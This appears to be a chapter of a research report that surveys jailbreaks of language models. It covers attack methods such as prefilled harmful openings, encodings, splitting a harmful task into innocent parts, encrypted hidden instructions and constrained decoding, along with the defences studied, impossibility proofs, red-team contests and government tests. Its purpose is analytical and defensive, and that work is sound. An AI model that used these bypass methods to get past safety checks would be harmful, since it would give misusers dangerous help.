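Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the companies' own safety tests. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one and Claude answered none. But for every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The researchers then took two attacks and removed only the feature that was supposed to create the conflict. The number of requests GPT-4 answered fell from seven to two with one attack and from eight to none with the other. This supports the first explanation, although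 the sample is small.

The second explanation predicts that a more capable model can have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks. When the researchers put the requests into a certain encoding, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode them, but GPT-4 decoded them and gave harmful answers to about a third of them.

Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that involved role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks still worked. It also refused a harmless role-play request. A developer who fixes weaknesses one at a time may therefore make a model refuse more harmless requests and still leave other weaknesses in place.

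These were 2023 models, and the researchers could confirm their explanations only indirectly because they could not see the companies' training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the specific reasons for these failures as still insufficiently understood, and refines the two explanations by examining which domains of language a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental support for mismatched generalisation.

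### Refusals that depend on the first few words

One weakness of safety training is that it can mostly change how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this in Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5. At each point in an answer, they compared each model's next-token distributions before and after safety training. The KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the two versions of the model continued it in much the same way.

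The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cuts the probability of the opening from 70% to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest at 90%. The probability of the whole answer falls from 63% to 0.09%, so the model looks very safe in ordinary tests. But if anything gets the model past the opening, it still completes the harmful answer 90% of the time.

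Safety training can easily succeed by changing how a model's answers begin. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues made these same models begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, because text that starts with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then stop. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the language model writes, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

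This account explains several failures. Some interfaces let a user supply the first words of the answer, which skips the part that training changed. Unusual sampling settings make an unlikely opening more common. The account also fits the earlier result in which Llama 2 answered half of a set of harmful requests at least once in 100 ordinary tries.

To fix the problem, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 256 "safety recovery" examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The refusal came at the start in half of the training draws and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the other half. They also trained the model to repeat its original answers to harmless requests, to keep it useful. The table shows attack success rates, with two figures where they used two sets of requests.

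| What the attack relied on | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |
| Automatically optimised input | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |

The repair worked best in the situation it was designed for. Optimised inputs still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time, so shallow training is probably not the only reason they work. The repaired model also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples. The repair made the model only slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

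Later work suggests that the depth of a refusal depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with training in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed every token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 2.7 times as strong with staged training. Models trained in stages also resisted supplied openings better. Both results fit Qi and colleagues' account, although staged training may also have helped in other ways.

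A model whose refusals are shallow can still have information about the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal activations there. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly those activations separated it from harmless ones. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens. So the model's activations can contain good evidence of harm that has little influence on the next token, and a detector that reads them can use evidence that the model's own refusals do not.

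### A small model that guides a large one

Retraining a large model with recovery examples is expensive, so Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, trained a small model instead and used it to steer a larger one. This combines the two safeguards, because the small model learns deep refusals in training and decoding transfers them to the larger model.

The method, SSD, builds on a technique for speeding up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, instead of writing them one by one. In SSD, the small model is a 1.1-billion-parameter version of TinyLlama that Wang and colleagues trained on recovery examples. SSD combines the two models' probabilities with the same formula as SafeDecoding and records how many drafted tokens it accepts in each group of seven.

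On harmless requests, the two models tend to agree. Once a harmful answer has begun, the large model tends to continue it while the small one tends to refuse, so the acceptance rate falls. SSD uses this rate to set how much weight the small model gets. While agreement is high, SSD chooses among tokens that both models rank highly, or relies on the large model if that model's top choices are missing from that group. When agreement drops, it also considers tokens that only the small model ranks highly, such as the start of a refusal, and gives the small model more weight.

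The table shows how often a model continued a harmful answer after the attacker had supplied the first 20 tokens, and how accurately it solved school mathematics problems. "Retrained" means that the researchers trained the large model itself on recovery examples. They did not do this for the 13B model.

| | No added safeguard | SafeDecoding | Retrained | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B: attack success | 34.2% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
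| Llama 2 13B: attack success | 32.4% | 30.6% | – | 5.5% |
| Vicuna 7B: attack success | 68.8% | 68.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 7B: maths accuracy | 15.9% | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 13B: maths accuracy | 32.3% | 31.5% | – | 26.5% |
| Vicuna 7B: maths accuracy | 24.6% | 15.5% | 11.0% | 22.4% |

SafeDecoding did almost nothing here, as in the earlier test on Vicuna. It steers only the first few tokens, and the attacker had already supplied those. SSD can intervene later. It also barely increased over-refusal. On XSTest, Llama 2 7B wrongly refused 20.8% of harmless prompts with SSD, 20.0% without it, and 29.6% after retraining. SSD made generation 8% to 29% faster, with the largest gain on the 13B model.

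The drawback is that a weak model now influences a stronger one. Wang and colleagues say SSD largely preserves usefulness, but the 13B model lost nearly a fifth of its accuracy in mathematics. They tested nothing larger, and the loss could grow as the gap between the two models widens. On Vicuna, SSD also did slightly worse against other kinds of jailbreak than SafeDecoding and retraining did.

Mismatched generalisation is probably a problem too. A 1.1-billion-parameter model can counter a harmful answer only if it can interpret what the answer is about. Wei and colleagues argue that a safeguard may need to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because otherwise attackers can use the model's abilities that the safeguard lacks. SSD makes refusals deeper, but there is little reason to expect it to extend them to requests that only the large model can interpret.

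### A proof that some input will work

Better training might fix any one of these faults. But *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if a bad behaviour still has any probability above zero after training, some input will bring it out.

They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

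P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

Here α is the weight of the bad part before the user has typed anything, and safety training can make it tiny. But the user's text changes the weights, because a model tends to continue a text in the way it began. By Bayes' rule, after a given prompt,

odds of the bad part = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt)

If the prompt consists of text that the bad part is more likely to write than the other part, each sentence typically multiplies these odds by about e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are. A long enough prompt therefore overcomes any fixed α above zero, however small.

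To state the result exactly, Wolf and colleagues score each sentence's behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and suppose that the bad part's average score is never above some negative number γ. For any small margin ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is about

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

With an α of one in a billion, a β of 5 and an ε of 0.1, this comes to about five sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds less than one and a half sentences, so safer training lengthens the attacker's task only a little.

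The theorem extends to some other safeguards. If the developer puts instructions to behave well before the user's text, the prompt needed to overcome them grows in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text and shift the odds back towards good behaviour, so the user has to write more. Choosing the best of n answers adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the prompt the user needs, which is less than one sentence for 100 answers and a β of 5.

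How well this applies to a deployed system depends on four assumptions. One is that α is above zero, which is realistic after RLHF with a KL penalty.

Another condition is that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the text gets. Without it, extra sentences might not shift the odds, so non-zero probability is not enough, though people sometimes quote the theorem as if it were. No one can separate a real model into its good and bad parts, so Wolf and colleagues instead trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and compared it with the ordinary chat version. The difference between them stayed at about 20 per sentence, and a few sentences written by the disagreeable copy were enough to make the ordinary model disagreeable too.

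The third assumption is that one can score behaviour a sentence at a time, and that the bad part behaves badly after any prompt. This assumption fits rudeness better than technical help. The experiment counts a single disagreeable sentence as a success, but someone planning an attack may need several pages of correct instructions. A model could adopt a malicious tone and still get the chemistry wrong.

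The last assumption is that the user can send the prompt and read the reply. In a commercial service, a classifier may block either the prompt or the reply, or the company may close the account. The theorem describes only what the model would write, so it doesn't account for these measures.

Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version before safety training. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out, since a higher β means a shorter prompt is enough.

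Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different proof in *Mission Impossible*. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a certain weapon, and a query, which is the wording around it. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, that an attacker can change only the query, and that the model can still give the harmful answers after safety training. Under these assumptions, developers cannot fully prevent jailbreaks.

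The third of those assumptions may not hold for knowledge that the model never acquired. If a developer leaves the relevant texts out of the first stage of training, no prompt can recover facts that the model hasn't learned and cannot work out. Su and colleagues also propose a change to the RLHF objective to make safe answers more likely. They report that it performed better than ordinary RLHF against two sets of attacks without reducing general performance. A proof that perfect safety is impossible therefore does not rule out large improvements.

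### What a check on the text cannot see

A classifier outside the model avoids some of these problems but has its own limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about form, such as a ban on listed slurs, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crime. Software can check the first kind exactly, but the paper gives two reasons why perfect checking is impossible for the second.

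One reason is that no general method can decide from a program's text whether it will behave in a given way, including harmfully. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but the long struggle to detect viruses shows that the problem is also hard on real ones.

The other reason is that the model can disguise harmful text by converting it into a form that only the user can convert back. If the model can carry out any such conversion and the checker sees only the output, any innocent-looking output could be harmful text in disguise, so the checker must either allow everything or block everything. Real models can't follow every conversion accurately, and the strict result doesn't apply to a checker that also sees the prompt. Anthropic addressed a practical version of this weakness by replacing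 separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier.

Checking a whole conversation doesn't help if the user splits a harmful task into several conversations that are each innocent. Ransomware searches folders, encrypts files and sends messages, but so does ordinary software. Someone who asks for these parts separately may get useful answers to each, and only the combination is criminal. The harm lies in the user's purpose, which the text doesn't reveal.

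Glukhov and colleagues also point out that this argument is limited, because the user has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. Any model will print the letters of the alphabet, and any set of instructions consists of letters, but the letters help only someone who already has the instructions. Combining harmless answers is therefore most useful to people who already have some expertise.

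Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much innocent answers can reveal. A small model had to answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, and could consult a larger model behind a filter. In one condition, it asked harmless-looking questions related to the topic. In the other, it used a standard automated jailbreak to try to get the answer directly. The researchers scored the help as

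p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

where p is the probability that the small model gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 80% scores 0.93.

On biology, the harmless-looking questions averaged 0.95 with one small model and 0.59 with another, while the jailbreak averaged 0.43 and 0.28. The questions also set off the filter less often. On chemistry, they had a clear advantage with only one of the two models. Picking the right option on a test is much easier than building a weapon, so the scores show that information leaked but don't show that it would have enabled an attack.

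The same paper describes a defence that returns blank answers at random, more often when an answer could reveal more. This guarantees a limit on the leak, but it withholds the same information from legitimate users. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence with such a guarantee involves this kind of trade-off.

A provider can also look at a user's requests together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) introduces questions that weak models without safeguards can't answer and stronger, safety-trained models refuse. Splitting up these questions gave attackers more help than earlier methods. Detectors that judged one prompt at a time tended to miss these attacks, and many other existing defences also struggled to recognise them. New defences that tracked a user's history showed promise.

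Requests are harder to track when a user spreads them across accounts or companies. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds that software agents can divide the parts of a task among other agents and tools, so that none of them receives the full context. It also notes that developers can't list every harmful intention for a monitor in advance. However, an agent carrying out a harmful plan often does some lesser harm, such as accessing passwords, several steps before the end, which may allow a monitor to detect the misuse earlier.

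### When a filter has less computing power than the model

Even with a clear definition of harm, a filter may lack the computing power to recognise it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this with time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, and running more computers in parallel doesn't speed up the solution.

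The proof describes a prompt that looks innocent but contains an encrypted harmful instruction, with the solution to a puzzle as the key. A powerful model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't solve it and so cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Companies want filters to use much less computation than the models they guard, so this gap is realistic. The proof also assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely accept but have not proved.

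The result is less worrying in practice because it depends on a specially constructed model. Ball and colleagues' model looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions it finds, and they concede that this behaviour may be contrived. They prove that some models defeat every fast filter, but not that today's models do. Their result for outputs, which covers even filters with more computing power than the model, also relies on a specially constructed model and definition of harm.

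They conclude that no one can make a model safe with filters that lack access to its weights and internal workings. Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations, so this conclusion does not apply to it. If the model decoded a hidden instruction, traces of it might appear in the activations, and the probe could use them without repeating the model's computation. The proof does not guarantee that this would work, but it gives a reason to prefer detectors inside the model to small ones outside it.

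### Why an imperfect safeguard can still help

Safeguards can still be useful despite these arguments. Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to others in computer security, where perfect protection is also impossible and defenders rely on controlling access and monitoring users. They acknowledge that better detection makes a bypass harder, even though it can't rule one out. The aim is then to make misuse require more time, skill or risk than most people will accept.

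Detection hinders attackers most when failed attempts have consequences. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of leading the provider, after a review, to close the account. Without closures, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. With closures, the safeguard is no more accurate, but the chance of success before losing the account is 1 in 6, so an attacker would need about six accounts on average.

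Using several layers of safeguards also makes an attack take more effort, but only if the layers fail on different requests. If a model wrongly complies with 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 10%, both fail on 1% if their errors are independent. If the same unusual wording defeats both, the figure could be as high as 10%. Developers risk this when they train both on similar examples, because both could then have the same gaps.

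These calculations assume that every attacker starts without a known jailbreak. But someone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and others can then use it with little skill or patience until the provider blocks it. The difficulty of misuse therefore depends on both how hard a weakness is to find and how quickly the provider finds and fixes it.

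## How often do determined users get through, and does that reduce misuse?

Skilled testers have found some way past the safeguards of every leading model they have attacked for long enough, but the effort required varies widely. In July 2026, finding a reliable bypass cost less than $100 for one leading model and more than $14,000 for another. Safeguards probably stop many people who have little skill or patience. They do much less to stop organised offenders, who can switch to whichever capable model is easiest to misuse.

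### A contest with 5.7 million attempts

From 16 to 27 November 2026, Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 4,508 people attacked models without knowing which ones they were. They sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Success rates varied widely between participants. Only 1,179, about 26%, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every message had the average 2.8% chance of success, independent of the others, someone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Many participants must therefore have given up early, or success must have depended heavily on skill. Both are probably true, so 2.8% is too low for an expert and too high for a novice.

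The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so a conversation that succeeds on its tenth message has a success rate of 10%, even though the attacker got what they wanted. But participants who found an attack that worked may have used it repeatedly, which would raise the average.

Participants also had different incentives from criminals. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the relaunched contest offered $300,000 in prizes. Prize money attracts skilled people, who can fail thousands of times without risking arrest.

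### The price of a reliable bypass

FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get dependable help from a model. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. They then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the same conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model.

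| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | more than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | more than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models. Some used components that a person could find in about 15 minutes in public forums and code repositories. The prices are based on an attacker who makes little effort. Expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

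The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Building one would add to the cost, but an attacker could avoid the cost entirely by copying a working jailbreak from a forum. For the two stronger models, $14,000 is only a lower estimate, based on the attacks FAR.AI chose to run. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that finding no universal jailbreak in these tests does not certify a model as secure.

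Every weakness FAR.AI found was of a known type that other developers already defended against. The difference between $58 and $14,000 therefore seems to come mostly from how much work each company has put into safeguards. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, are consistent with this. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks.

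The institute had broken every model it tested by then, but the time this took had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute later needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

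### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a single bypass led the US government to restrict Fable 5, a commercial model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

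The government then learned of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

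Anthropic complied but objected that the bypass was narrow and the flaws it exposed were minor. It argued that recalling models on these grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government and Amazon had reviewed the same evidence and could have disputed it.

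On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the option to reimpose the restrictions.

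OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. When it released the model to the public on 9 July, it disclosed in its technical report that the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, reports that these worked even for long tasks in which the model found software flaws and developed ways to exploit them.

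The institute often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, but OpenAI had given it access that ordinary users lack. OpenAI said it had worked to reproduce and mitigate these jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, so the institute's success suggests that automated searches can miss jailbreaks that specialists find.

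Less than three weeks later, FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI's fixes may have helped and the institute's specialists had better access than FAR.AI's simulated low-effort attacker. But a government agency or a criminal group with experts might get through for much less than $14,000.

The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks look more serious than the Fable bypass because they were universal and covered complete tasks, but only the Fable bypass led to a shutdown. The government may have had reasons it did not publish, but Anthropic was right that the industry had no agreed way to judge severity. Anthropic's proposed scale has four criteria: how far a bypass takes someone beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find it. The Fable bypass would score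 very low on the first criterion.

In December 2026, the UK institute published results from its most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for testing hacking ability. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it. The institute ran the test with the safeguards off, so it measured what the models could do for an attacker who bypassed them, not how hard they would be to bypass.

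### Four chatbots and an undercover test

In spring 2026, GAO tested what patient users could get from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with ordinary accounts. It randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced information that could help someone carry out the attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing or removing information, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

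They did not succeed at first. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, says they started with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four chatbots. Someone who copied one of these prompts and then gave up would have got nothing useful.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses in the test and judged that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. That would be an excellent result on a benchmark that grades each response separately. GAO judged the information as a whole and found it sufficient for an attack. Both judgments can be right if most of the useful information came from responses that the policy allows.

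GAO had experts, including a bomb squad commander, check the plans, and its investigators visited some of the suggested locations but did not build anything. A "viable" plan was one that a person could probably carry out, though the attack might still have failed. GAO says the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Timing a second group that had only a search engine would help check that estimate.

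ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the investigators ran the experiment only once with each chatbot. All four attempts succeeded. That is too few attempts to estimate the success rate precisely, but the result would be unlikely if such attempts usually failed. Even with a true success rate of 50%, all four would succeed only about 6% of the time. GAO did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan, so readers cannot use the test to rank the companies. All four companies say they have since improved their safeguards.

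### Does training stop anyone who intends harm?

Years before these tests, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argued in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that such failures were to be expected. They credited RLHF with making chatbots fit for the public, because ordinary users no longer ran into abusive text by accident, but they called it pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. A government can train its own model, and a scammer can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open one.

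Narayanan and colleagues treat casual adversaries differently, giving the example of a teenager who wants a chatbot to write dozens of bullying messages. Such people use finished products and will not install and modify a model, so training helps to stop them, along with monitoring and account bans. The essay's title therefore overstates its argument, because a bully intends harm and the essay accepts that training makes it harder for him.

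The later evidence supports much of this. Specialists do get through, and about three quarters of Gray Swan's participants tried but never did. But protection against casual adversaries is less reliable than the essay suggests. In CCDH's tests, chatbots usually gave practical help to users who had hinted at violence, even without a jailbreak.

The essay's argument about skilled attackers assumes that a model they control is good enough for the job. That is a fair assumption for scams and disinformation, the essay's examples, but a less safe one for finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Attackers who need that ability can't download Mythos, and few could afford to train an equivalent, so the difficulty of bypassing the hosted version's safeguards does matter for them.

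This objection applies more to extending the essay's conclusion to whole products than to what it says about RLHF. Fable's classifiers contribute a great deal to its resistance, and Narayanan and colleagues explicitly left input and output filters out of their analysis. They also compared model alignment with content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little damage and moderators can clean up afterwards. They warned that the comparison might fail as AI systems gained autonomy, and a model that can break into a network unaided is such a case.

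### The argument from cost and delay

Companies no longer promise that their safeguards will stop everyone. Anthropic says it aims to make any bypass either narrow or very resource-intensive, and to detect and shut down the ones that work. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 focus on making large-scale malicious use harder. Such safeguards can reduce misuse even if a patient attacker would eventually get through.

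An attacker's cost of keeping access depends on how long each jailbreak lasts as well as how hard it is to find. If each one costs $14,000 and the provider blocks it after a week, continuous access costs about $730,000 a year, compared with $14,000 if the provider takes a year to block it. Fast repairs can raise this cost as much as a large improvement in the original safeguard, provided that each repair forces the attacker to start again.

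That condition may not hold. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Stanislav Fort, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes on GPT-5.6, says such fixes block only the specific attacks and leave the general weakness. If so, the next jailbreak may be an easy variation on the last.

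Cost also deters some offenders much more than others. A teenager with a grudge is unlikely to spend $58 to find a jailbreak, let alone $14,000. A criminal business that takes in $2,000 a day would recover the $14,000 within a week.

### What real offenders do

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. According to the status reports, the wider effort employed at least hundreds of people and ran AI models, many of them Chinese, on its own computers.

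OpenAI's model refused to help with that part of the planning, but the refusal apparently did not stop the campaign. It may still have made the campaign slower or less effective, though nobody outside the operation can measure that.

Other offenders gave the model little reason to refuse. The operators of a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write advertisements, analyse accounts and translate messages between supervisors and workers. OpenAI thinks they were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Many of these requests would look ordinary on their own, so training a model to refuse harmful requests could do little to stop them. OpenAI banned their ChatGPT accounts after looking at the activity as a whole.

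AI did not always make much difference to the operations that used it. In one influence campaign, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes such differences mainly to how popular the posting accounts were. If OpenAI is right, refusing every request from the campaign would have done it only limited damage.

Some reported cases are more dangerous. The Decoder describes an Anthropic report in which a criminal used the company's coding tool as an autonomous agent. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Most people who try to build a missile would fail anyway, so the failure alone is not evidence that the safeguards worked.

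Threat reports are good evidence that misuse happens, but they can't be used to measure how much of it safeguards prevent. They cover only people whom a company caught on its own service, and the company chooses which cases to publish. It doesn't report people who gave up after one refusal, and it can't see what people do after they move to a model on their own computer. More cases in a later report could mean more misuse or better detection. The harm in known cases is also uncertain, because much of the evidence comes from what the offenders typed. For example, OpenAI could not verify that the romance scammers were making thousands of dollars a day.

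### The cheapest capable model

An offender who fails with one model can try another, so the cost of misuse depends on the easiest model that can do the job:

cost of help with a task = lowest bypass cost among the models capable of it

For a task that all four models in FAR.AI's test could do, a user would need to pay only $58, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5. Doubling the cost of breaking Fable 5 would not change that. If Grok became as secure as Fable, the user could still break Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. The cost would reach $14,000 only after both Grok and Gemini improved. For a task that only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could do, it would already be more than $14,000.

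Davies found open-weight models, which are freely available, 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. At that ratio, a bypass that takes seven hours on a hosted model would take about half an hour. The developer also can't close an account or block a jailbreak on a copy that someone else is running. An AI policy paper on the blog Educated Guesswork concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical for this reason, and that efforts should go towards limiting the damage instead. Narayanan and colleagues likewise recommend defending the likely targets, such as social media and software.

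Safeguards on hosted models can therefore do most to prevent misuse that open models can't yet support. In the Fable 5 case, blocking the bypass took almost nothing away from attackers, since Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could find the same flaws. Protecting the abilities that only Mythos had would matter more, but the reported bypass did not give access to them.

The protection lasts until an open model catches up, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime. A delay does little to prevent scams, because existing open models are already good enough for them, but it could help a lot against cyberattacks. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so defenders with access to such a model can repair software before attackers have an equally capable one. OpenAI also warns that this opportunity may narrow as models get better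 at attacking.

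## What is left when the user controls the decoder or the weights?

RLHF can make a model very likely to refuse a harmful request, but a hard constraint on the decoder can still reduce the probability of that refusal to zero. The two safeguards therefore conflict when the user, rather than the developer, chooses the constraint. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that user-supplied output constraints weakened refusals in ten models, some of them commercial.

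### Staying harmless inside a required format

Ordinary safety training compares refusals with harmful answers, so it teaches a model little about what to write when it can't refuse. A hypothetical model might refuse a harmful request 98% of the time, give a harmful answer in the required format 1.9% of the time, and write something harmless in that format 0.1% of the time. If the decoder enforces the format and leaves no room for a refusal, the harmful answer accounts for 1.9 of the remaining 2 percentage points, so its probability rises to 95%. If training had swapped the last two probabilities, it would rise to only 5%, yet the model's refusal rate would be the same in tests that don't enforce the format.

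Zhang and colleagues' repair, CodeShield, trains the model on this second choice. It uses DPO to teach the model to prefer a refusal in words to harmless code, and harmless code to harmful code. The researchers assembled 2,000 requests for malicious software and paired each with five ordinary programs picked at random from a public collection. Each program is ranked below a refusal in one comparison and above harmful code in another, which makes 20,000 comparisons. The programs vary because a model with only one fallback would lose its protection under any format that excluded it. The researchers also trained the model on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve its skill.

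The table gives the average share of malicious requests that produced harmful content on two tests, and the share of ordinary coding tasks that the model solved on its first attempt. "Refusals only" is the same training without the harmless programs.

| | No repair | Refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: harmful, free output | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: harmful, constrained | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
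| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: coding tasks solved | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: harmful, free output | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: harmful, constrained | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: coding tasks solved | 49.3% | 44.9% | 51.5% |
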